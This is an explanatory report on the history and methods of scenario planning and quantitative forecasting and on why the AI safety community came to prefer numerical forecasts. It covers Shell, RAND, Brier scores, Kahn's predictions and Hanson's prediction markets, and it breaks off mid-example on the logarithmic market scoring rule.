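# How AI safety came to favor quantitative forecasting over scenario planning

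## Background: scenarios, forecasts and the AI safety community

Scenario planning and quantitative forecasting are two ways of preparing for an uncertain future. Scenario planners write several contrasting, plausible accounts of the future, usually without probabilities, and look for plans that would work in all of them. Quantitative forecasters assign a probability or a date to a defined event, so that anyone can later check their accuracy. Strategists at the American research organization RAND and executives at the oil company Shell made scenarios a standard planning tool in the decades after the Second World War. The people who worry most about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence face at least as much uncertainty, but they have mostly responded with numerical forecasts, such as a median year for the arrival of human-level AI or a percentage chance of disaster.

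### The AI safety community

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the view that any project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk. On that view, the field would include work on biased hiring software as well as work on human extinction.

The AI safety community in the narrower sense consists of overlapping circles of researchers, funders and forum writers concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It grew out of two movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists, who gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, try to reason with explicit probabilities. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Effective altruists try to use reason and evidence to do the most good, and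 their largest AI funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the history of both movements and warns that the people in them disagree vastly. In 2025 somewhat over a thousand people worked full time on catastrophic AI risk, at nonprofits such as the research group Epoch AI, at AI companies and in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

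*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the AI safety network as a single "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. It identifies four sites where the community produces knowledge: web forums and career advising, safety research, prize competitions, and AI forecasting. The list places forecasting near the center of the culture, though it doesn't compare forecasting with scenario planning.

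Forecasts matter so much to the AI safety community because many of its decisions depend on when an event will happen. The community usually forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Others define it differently, and forecasts vary with the definition.

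Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the date is 2027, today's leading companies will very likely build the system, and detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most useful. If it is 2035 or 2045, it makes more sense to reach out to high school students, who need time to become useful, and to back candidates for junior political office. It also makes more sense to build up safety research in China, which is more likely to lead the field if AGI comes late.

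In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a smaller example of a calculation that requires a probability. A book takes about five years to have real impact, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at roughly 1 in 5, so he estimates that a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

### One question, two kinds of answer

Take the question "when will AI do most remote work?", where remote work means jobs that people do entirely through a computer.

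A forecaster first makes the wording precise. "Most" has to become a percentage, and "do" has to become either "be able to do" or "have taken over", which may happen years apart. In 2023 the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each answered a more precise version, forecasting when AI would become capable of taking over 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Each assigned probabilities to a range of years. Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that the three curves had the same shape, a peak followed by a long tail to the right, and overlapped a good deal. Their medians were not close. A forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's median for this question was at one time 2027, while Erdil has given 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

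A planner can learn more from a forecaster's full probability distribution than from its median. On the related question of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converts this distribution into probabilities for American presidential terms: 28% for the term that began in 2025, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

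A scenario team would instead follow the usual procedure, which Vipul Naik describes in *Claim* (2014), a LessWrong post that defends scenarios as the better tool for thinking about AI. The team separates predetermined elements, which every story shares, from critical uncertainties, which vary between stories. It writes the stories in considerable detail, identifies early indicators of each, and often looks for strategies that are robust to all of them.

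Suppose a labor ministry commissions such an exercise. An aging workforce might be a predetermined element. The critical uncertainties might be how capable AI becomes and how readily employers and courts accept it. The ministry is weighing a large emergency fund for displaced office workers against an unemployment insurance scheme whose payments rise automatically with layoffs. The scores below, out of ten, are invented for illustration.

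| Story | Signpost | Emergency fund | Automatic insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid replacement: AI agents take over nearly all remote jobs by 2030 | Agents finish multiweek software projects on their own | 10 | 7 |
| Slow adoption: the agents are capable, but liability law and wary customers hold employers back | Insurers refuse to cover agents' mistakes | 2 | 5 |
| Stall: progress levels off and AI remains an assistant into the 2040s | AI companies cancel data centers | 0 | 4 |

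A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows which story is unfolding. Sarma and colleagues propose the one in the top row as a trigger for revising plans that assume a late arrival. The fund does very well in one story and wastes its money in another. The insurance does tolerably in all three, so the team would recommend it without estimating how likely any of the stories is.

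Exercises of this kind belong to a wider profession called foresight. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) describes foresight experts as exploring plausible futures and developing strategies to help governments and other organizations prepare. Differences in vocabulary cause confusion between the two camps. *Foresight for AGI Safety Strategy*, a 2022 forum post by a writer with experience in both government and technical AI safety, says "Foresight is not forecasting." People the writer knew outside effective altruism took forecasting to mean short-term prediction, reliable for perhaps a year, while people in AI safety used it for estimates about 2040 and beyond. The post recommends foresight for horizons of five to fifteen years but offers no track record to support that range.

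Forecasters can reply that a set of possible futures is more useful with probabilities attached, because the probabilities show where to focus first. The post's author accepted much of this in a later clarification and hoped for scenarios weighted by probability and impact.

### Deep uncertainty

Some scenario planners object that it may not be possible to assign probabilities to their scenarios. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), scenario planners hold that there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of their plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate the odds.

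The planners' predicament is called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main driving forces relate to each other, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. A roulette player's uncertainty is not deep, because the odds are known. People arguing about AGI disagree about how progress works, how fast it will go, and sometimes whether AGI would be good.

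Suppose rapid replacement in the ministry's table has probability *p*, and the other two stories are equally likely. The expected score of the emergency fund is then 1 + 9*p*, and that of the insurance is 4.5 + 2.5*p*, so the fund scores higher only if *p* is above about 54%. An adviser who puts *p* at 70% would choose the fund, by 7.3 to 6.25. An adviser who puts it at 20% would choose the insurance, by 5 to 2.8. If the ministry has no good reason to trust one adviser over the other, it can't use expected scores to choose between the plans, and a plan that is acceptable in every row starts to look attractive.

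Many people in AI safety would still want the calculation. The list of mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, includes choosing a plan that minimizes regret over one that maximizes impact. Regret here is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. In the table, the insurance has a worst-case regret of 3 and the fund has one of 4, so a regret-minimizer picks the insurance whatever *p* is. The disagreement probably comes partly from who is deciding. A ministry has only one insurance system, so it can't tolerate failure the way a foundation that makes hundreds of grants can.

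### How to score a forecast

Numerical forecasts are attractive largely because people can grade them. The usual grade is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed for weather forecasts. In its common modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and a lower average is better.

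In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps for every category, so his version doubles these figures. *The Brier Score* (2023) explains that a 70% forecast of rain is also a 30% forecast of no rain. If it rains, each forecast adds 0.09, for a total of 0.18. If it stays dry, the total is 0.98. The original scale therefore runs from 0 to 2 and the modern one from 0 to 1, so anyone comparing scores from different publications needs to know which version each one uses.

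Brier wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *f*. On the modern scale, where lower scores are better, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, so the expected score is lowest when *f* equals *p*. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% scores 0.21 on average, while one who states 50% scores 0.25 and one who states 100% scores 0.30.

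His paper also gives a baseline that good forecasts should beat. In a sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *Brier score composition* (2015) illustrates it with forecasts about Australia's central bank. One group of forecasts gave an average probability of 66% that the bank would leave things unchanged, but it did so only half the time, so the forecasts were overconfident. Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. The person who gave a 30% chance of rain every day in Brier's sample was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts did not help distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

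All of this depends on having outcomes to check. Weather forecasters get one every day, but AGI forecasters have none yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 can eventually be scored, but a single score is very weak evidence of whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky. Forecasters can build up a record sooner by predicting nearer milestones, although skill at those may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

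### Why a scenario set has no Brier score

Brier's formula requires categories that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, with probabilities that add up to 1. The ministry's three stories are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Adoption could be slow for five years and then rapid, which would mix two of them, and a war or a ban on AI agents would fall outside all three. The team also gave the stories no probabilities. A critic could assign each story one third, but would then be scoring a forecast that the team never made.

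Comparing the stories with later events isn't much more useful. A detailed story almost never comes true in every detail, so someone has to judge whether the resemblance is close enough. A team can also improve its chance of a near match by writing several very different stories, without knowing anything more about the future. The planners can fairly answer that they meant to test the ministry's plans, not to predict anything, but that leaves an outsider with no simple way to tell a good scenario team from a bad one. Naik suggested that this perhaps drew rationalists to quantitative forecasting, as a way to set themselves apart from what looked like a "wishy-washy realm" of unfalsifiable stories.

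Forecasters can, however, assign a probability to each individual signpost and score it like any other forecast. For "Insurers will refuse to cover AI agents' mistakes by the end of 2028," they would first need to define "refuse" carefully enough.

### How clean the contrast is

The claim that AI safety came to favor quantitative forecasting over scenario planning means that forecasting attracted more of the community's money, talent and attention. This report examines why, but the claim itself needs to be treated with care for two reasons.

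Scenarios never vanished from AI safety. In 2014 Naik knew of no formal scenario analysis of AGI, but he could list several works that fit a looser definition, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. AI 2027, the best-known document on AI timelines of recent years, is a story. The Forethought note on arrival dates describes three futures and deliberately leaves aside their relative likelihood, as a scenario planner would. But it sorts those futures by date, whereas a corporate planning team would more likely have sorted them by who controls the technology or how governments respond.

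Planners outside AI safety have long wanted numbers. According to an article in Lawfare, Henry Kissinger, who was then running American foreign policy, wished in 1973 for "estimates of the relevant betting odds", but the government has traditionally relied on qualitative expert analysis, scenario exercises and war games. At RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed an approach to long-term policy that, according to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), combines narrative scenarios with quantitative decision methods. RAND now also runs a crowd forecasting operation, which it hopes to make the world's leading one on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

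Some recent work tries to combine the two methods. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes that a team write scenarios as usual, break them down into drivers and signals, and turn the signals into questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities. The team then uses the answers to revise the scenarios, and re-examines its assumptions if a result is surprising. Sarma and colleagues start instead with AI timelines that forecasters have already produced. They advise governments to use these timelines as defense planners use a Taiwan contingency, which they plan for even if they think it unlikely.

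## Scenarios at RAND and Shell, and the scoring of Herman Kahn's predictions

RAND has long been interested in both scenarios and calculation. Herman Kahn, who developed scenarios there, began as a specialist in calculation. RAND hired him as a mathematical physicist in 1947, when he was 25. According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a dissertation that draws on company and think-tank archives, he became an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by running many random trials. Kahn liked to explain them with solitaire. Working through every possible shuffle to find the chance of winning would take more than a lifetime, but anyone can estimate it by playing a thousand games and counting the wins.

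This works because solitaire has fixed rules. In a model of nuclear war, the analyst has to supply the rules, and running more trials will not correct them if they are wrong. In a 1957 RAND survey of methods, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated "statistical uncertainty", which analysts can calculate, from "real uncertainty", which comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives and cannot be calculated. One of their examples was the weight that different people give to civilian and military lives, or to friendly, neutral and enemy ones. Real uncertainty is close to what RAND now calls deep uncertainty.

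Kahn dealt with it by writing scenarios. For him, a scenario was a hypothetical sequence of events that showed step by step how a situation such as a nuclear war might come about, and what each side could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. He said openly that he made scenarios up. He thought they forced analysts to face details they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and that even a flawed conjecture was often better than "a deliberate blank". According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Kahn had no use for probabilities in them.

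Another RAND mathematician, Olaf Helmer, helped develop a different technique, the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organizers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the rest. The result is usually an estimate or a date, so Delphi is an ancestor of the expert surveys that AI forecasters use. Scenario planning and quantitative forecasting therefore both have roots at RAND, which still runs scenario exercises, some now about advanced AI.

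Kahn left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, a think tank north of New York City. From 1964 it sold companies a program on the future for $5,000 to $25,000, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first clients. In 1967 Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became an unexpected bestseller. It described a "Standard World", in which existing trends such as economic growth continued, and a set of "Canonical Variations", in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly. Two Shell planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, attended Hudson's seminars and took the scenario method back to their company.

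### How Shell's planners worked

Shell had been planning with forecasts. A planning system it introduced in 1965 covered the next six years, from the oil well to the gas station, and assumed more or less steady growth. In *Scenarios*, his own account of what followed, Wack (1985) explains why he came to distrust this approach. He thought that managers rely on forecasts because they are often right, but that forecasts fail at the turning points, when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

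Shell's early scenarios were not much better. At the company's French subsidiary, Wack built four stories from two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The stories suggested only simplistic strategies that contradicted each other. A later set for the whole group included a story with no surprises and others with slow growth or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Senior managers could see that these stories were consistent, but did not know how to use them.

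Wack's team then began looking harder for predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that floods will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days and Benares some days later.

To find the equivalent in the oil business, the team compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the income productively. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it produced as much as importers wanted, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. Indonesia had a large population and badly needed money, but it had too little oil. Wack concluded that no country had both the reserves and the motive to keep up with demand, so exporters would hold oil back and the price would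 rise.

The critical uncertainties that remained were when the price would jump, by how much, and how governments would respond. In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios, in two families, to Shell's top management.

| Story | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply is short from about 1975, and private companies deal with the problem |
| A2 | The same shortage, but governments take charge |
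| A3 | The same shortage, but nobody solves it and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within the supply |
| B2 | Exporters and importers make concessions and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Explorers find vast reserves, exporters pump as much as importers want, and no emergency ever calls for spare capacity |

The team considered the A family the most likely outcome. It wrote the B family mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the reserves that B3 required at 30% for each oil province. If three provinces had to succeed independently, the chance would be 0.3³, or under 3%. Wack's planners were thus willing to use a probability to discredit a scenario. Wack later thought that six scenarios were far too many and that they should have had proper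 names.

The team used events to choose between the stories, much as one would use signposts, though Wack does not describe a formal list of them. Signs of an economic boom in 1972 counted against B1, and in 1973 the team dropped the whole B family. It also named two publicly observable developments that could still postpone the shock: the discovery of reserves on a Middle Eastern scale in a country that could spend the revenue, and the seizure of exporting countries by importing ones.

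Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their existing strategies against two of the A stories, with B2 as a check. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock arrived 5 or 15 years late. A new oil facility took roughly 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay for. The phantoms let managers estimate how much they would regret it if Shell stopped building refineries and tankers but the old growth continued. The planners also simulated the shock arriving before, during and after a normal business downturn.

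### Did scenarios help Shell?

In October 1973 Arab exporters imposed an oil embargo, and prices soared. A year earlier, Shell's management had seen a scenario that placed an oil shortage in 1975. The introduction to Wack's article says that Shell was ready for the event, "if not the timing". It also credits the company with selling surplus oil in 1981, before a glut, while competitors were stockpiling.

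Wack himself was more modest about the effect on Shell's decisions, estimating that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers were acting on what they had heard. He thought the 1973 scenarios had more effect, partly because the embargo soon convinced the doubters, though it would have done so without any scenarios. The management magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios find it hard to turn them into decisions.

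Fosbrook is even more skeptical, and questions whether the scenarios were directly linked to Shell's strategy or financial success. Fosbrook calls the belief that scenarios let Shell anticipate the oil crises an "urban legend" that former Shell planners have disputed. Business journalists, ghostwriters and publishers built up Wack's reputation as a visionary from the late 1980s on, relying mostly on Shell insiders. Two articles by Shell staff from 1979 and 1980 present scenarios as a fairly ordinary planning tool and don't mention Wack.

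If Wack's account of the 1972 presentation is accurate, Shell's planners described a disruption in advance, and "legend" seems too strong a word for that narrow claim. It is much less clear that the scenario method deserves the credit. Before Shell adopted scenarios, one of its own studies of the year 2000 had already predicted that the oil market would turn in the sellers' favor, with sharp breaks in the price. By 1973 the team considered a rapid price rise certain and included it in its surprise-free story, which amounts to a forecast without a date. The scenarios probably helped mainly by getting people to listen to that forecast.

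There is no good comparison between Shell and companies that planned differently. Exxon was also using Hudson's work in the 1960s. General Electric, which adopted scenarios before Shell made them famous, lost considerable market share in the 1980s. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article defends the Shell approach by saying it "has never really been about predicting the future". That may be true, but much of the method's fame comes from one apparent prediction.

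### Scoring *The Year 2000*

Kahn's record is easier to check. *The Year 2000* includes a list of 100 technical innovations that he and Wiener thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later examined the list to learn how far it could trust long-range thinking. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher there who had earlier reviewed forecasting for MIRI, wrote up the results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

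He relied on Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), for which eight experts from industry and universities rated each of the 100 forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

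About 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. It rated human hibernation lowest and mining with nuclear explosives only slightly higher. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. Albright attributed this to computing's steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already established in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. This is encouraging for people who forecast AI from trends in computing power. But Albright divided the 100 forecasts among nine fields, an average of about eleven each, so a few judgments could change any one field's percentage considerably.

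The pass mark was also strict. A forecast would fail if seven of the eight experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, because the average would be 2.125. A simple majority vote might well have produced a figure above 45%. Muehlhauser noted that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but guessed that it made little difference to the overall result.

Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered that Kahn and Wiener might have expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or might have meant only that 90–95 of them each had a great likelihood of arriving, which could mean a probability anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

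Muehlhauser preferred the bolder reading because of another list in the book. After the 100 innovations come 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five either way gives odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If everything on the shorter list was less likely than everything on the longer one, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the 100 innovations a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser concluded that they were "hugely overconfident". By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

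The inference isn't certain, because Kahn and Wiener could have meant that the 25 items were less likely on the whole, with some overlap between the lists. But their forecasts score badly on any plausible reading. If they had put 90% on each of the 100 innovations and 45 had come true, their Brier score would be 0.45, while someone who put 50% on everything would score 0.25. With 70% on each, they would still score 0.31. Forecasts of 90% would do better than 50% on everything only if more than 70 innovations had arrived, and strict grading probably doesn't account for the difference between 45 and 70.

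Muehlhauser gave several reasons for caution. Many items were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed most about those. Nobody had polled other experts in 1967, so we cannot know how obvious or surprising the list was at the time. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future", but Muehlhauser answered that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

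He is surely right about the list. Kahn and Wiener called innovations "very likely" by a certain year and quoted betting odds for the next group, and those are forecasts despite the disclaimer elsewhere in the book. But Albright's panel did not rate the book's scenarios, the Standard World and its variations. Kahn and Wiener offered the Standard World as a baseline, and said it would be very surprising if 33 years went by without political and technological surprises. The 45% therefore measures only how well Kahn forecast technology. Judging him as a scenario planner would require knowing whether the executives who paid for his seminars made better plans than those who stayed away, and apparently no one has studied that.

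This distinction doesn't fully excuse the planners, because a team decides which stories to write, and which to treat as the standard case, partly by what it thinks is likely. If Kahn and Wiener were far too sure that the technologies they listed would arrive, a company that tested its plans mainly against their Standard World was preparing for a future with more wealth and more new technology than the one that came.

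### Muehlhauser's wider search

In 2019 Muehlhauser published a broader study, Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few, all with serious limitations, and commissioned another covering at least 400 forecasts. He mainly concluded that one can learn very little from any of them.

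Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a record of 50% correct might reflect either good judgment or wild overconfidence. They also had little incentive to be accurate, since in most cases nobody seems to have planned to check.

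The commissioned study added problems by treating every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The forecast was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the study marked it as wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the study.

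He had chosen the source documents himself, and one requirement was that their authors were trying to say which events were more or less likely, not merely to "paint possible futures". That makes sense in a study of accuracy, but it excluded scenarios like Shell's. In 2016 Muehlhauser had described his subject as the track record of long-range "forecasting and planning". Both reports he later published were about forecasts, so Open Philanthropy learned nothing from them about whether scenarios improve decisions.

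After the 2019 findings, Open Philanthropy decided to keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it could eventually learn from its own results. A scenario planner might have reasoned instead that if there is no evidence that anyone can forecast ten years ahead, it is wise to prepare for several futures. Open Philanthropy also gave priority to the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting studies avoided most of the flaws on Muehlhauser's list. However, most of the questions in Tetlock's later tournament closed within six months, so they revealed little about forecasts of ten years or more.

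### Karnofsky's milder reading

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a more generous view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test the critics' claim, he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they were famous for their fiction, not for having been right. Arb used only their nonfiction, and the figures below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" predictions are those that Arb's scorers thought went well beyond the expectations of the time.

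| Author | Correct, all predictions | Correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases. Counting those as failures would lower the overall figures to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

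Karnofsky considered this a decent record for casual guesses, and he viewed Albright's figure for Kahn and Wiener the same way. He observed that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, but that some look foolish because they were so sure of themselves. He therefore conceded that past forecasters had been overconfident, but not that they had been unable to see anything coming. He expected modern forecasts about AI to do better than the novelists', since the forecasters had spent thousands of hours on them, trained their calibration and stated probabilities. He thought that even forecasts only as good as Asimov's would be enough reason to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

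That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a subject deserves attention. It's too low for choosing between a plan for 2027 and a plan for 2045, because most of the predictions in Arb's collection had no clear date and the scorers had to fill one in.

Other scorers have been much harsher. The blogger Dan Luu went through the futurists on a Wikipedia list and found that all of them had poor records, including Patrick Dixon, with 10% accuracy, and the physicist Michio Kaku, with 3%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right, but Luu checked a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence for that figure and put the accuracy at 7%. Karnofsky mentions a separate assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Many of Kurzweil's predictions are so loosely worded that the result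 depends heavily on how generous the scorer is.

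## Robin Hanson's prediction markets and the rationalist case against detailed stories

The futurists whom Albright, Luu and others graded had lost no money by being wrong. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, wanted people who make claims about science and the future to bet on them. He dates the proposal to the fall of 1988 on his web page *Idea Futures* (Hanson, 1996). The first long version, *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), begins with the complaint that universities reward researchers "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right".

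Under Hanson's scheme, a bank sells coupons in pairs for $1 a pair. One coupon might pay $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and the other $1 if nobody does. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. People trade the coupons separately. If the first one sells for 23 cents, the price implies that the chance of a landing is about 23%. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 17 cents on each coupon bought at that price, and buying them pushes the price up.

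Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered to bet a small sum on his theory at odds of 1 to 4, which implies a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the market's estimate at 20%.

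Hanson's *Idea Futures* brought the proposal in 1992 to readers of *Extropy*, a journal for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He asked when nanotechnology would arrive, whether people could upload their minds to computers, and "When will A.I.s be bucking for my job?" He thought only people unhappy with how experts treated such subjects would build a market. Transhumanists also argued about these subjects on email lists, especially the Extropians list, where Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part.

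### The Policy Analysis Market

Work on prediction markets got its first serious funding in 2001 from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. Hanson, who was a member of one of the teams, describes what happened in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

The team chose as its subject military and political instability and how American policy might affect it, which was familiar ground for scenario planners. For each of eight countries, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement, quarter by quarter. They could also bet on combinations of these. Hanson's traders would have put a probability on each step of a story that a scenario team might have written, such as one in which American troops leave Saudi Arabia, the country becomes unstable, the trouble spreads to its neighbors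 and the oil price jumps.

In an early trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades. When a market offers so many combinations, two people seldom want to take opposite sides of the same one. The team then tested an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. In the laboratory, six traders using various mechanisms had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, the number needed to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker gave the most accurate results.

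The team planned to start on September 1, 2003, with a hundred testers who would each get $100. But a sample screen on the project's website included, as examples, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On July 28 two senators complained that the Pentagon was going to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks, and the secretary of defense announced the cancellation the next morning. Hanson calls the accusation false and notes that nobody in Congress had asked the team about it. But the senators' mistake is understandable, because DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) describes the wider program as an attempt to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

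DARPA's announcement also raised the question of whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to stop attacks. A trader who correctly sees an attack coming loses the bet if the authorities then stop it, as would a trader who bet on an AI disaster that governments prevented. A market can avoid this by taking bets on what will happen if nobody acts, but it has to cancel those bets if somebody does.

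The project ended before the public had made any trades, so it gives no evidence of how well such a market would have forecast events in the Middle East. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, later funded two successors, which *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes. DAGGRE ran from 2011 to 2013, with about 300 users a month and roughly 100 questions at a time on foreign events. SciCast, which was about to open when the paper was written, was meant to have about ten times as many users and questions and to cover science and technology.

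### How trades become a probability

The market maker follows a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) derives it from the kind of rule used to grade individual forecasters, such as Brier's.

The program sells shares in each possible outcome, and a share pays 1 if its outcome occurs. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of shares it has sold in outcome *i*, and let *b* be a constant that the market's sponsor chooses. The program keeps track of the quantity

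C = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

and charges each trader the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome *i*, which readers take as its probability, is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes. The prices therefore always add up to 1.

Suppose *b* is 100, there are two outcomes, and nobody has traded yet. A trader buys 20 "yes" shares.

| | "Yes" shares sold | "No" shares sold | C | Price of "yes" |
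|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3 | 50% |
| After | 20 | 0 | 100 ln(e^0.2 + 1) ≈ 79.8 | 55% |

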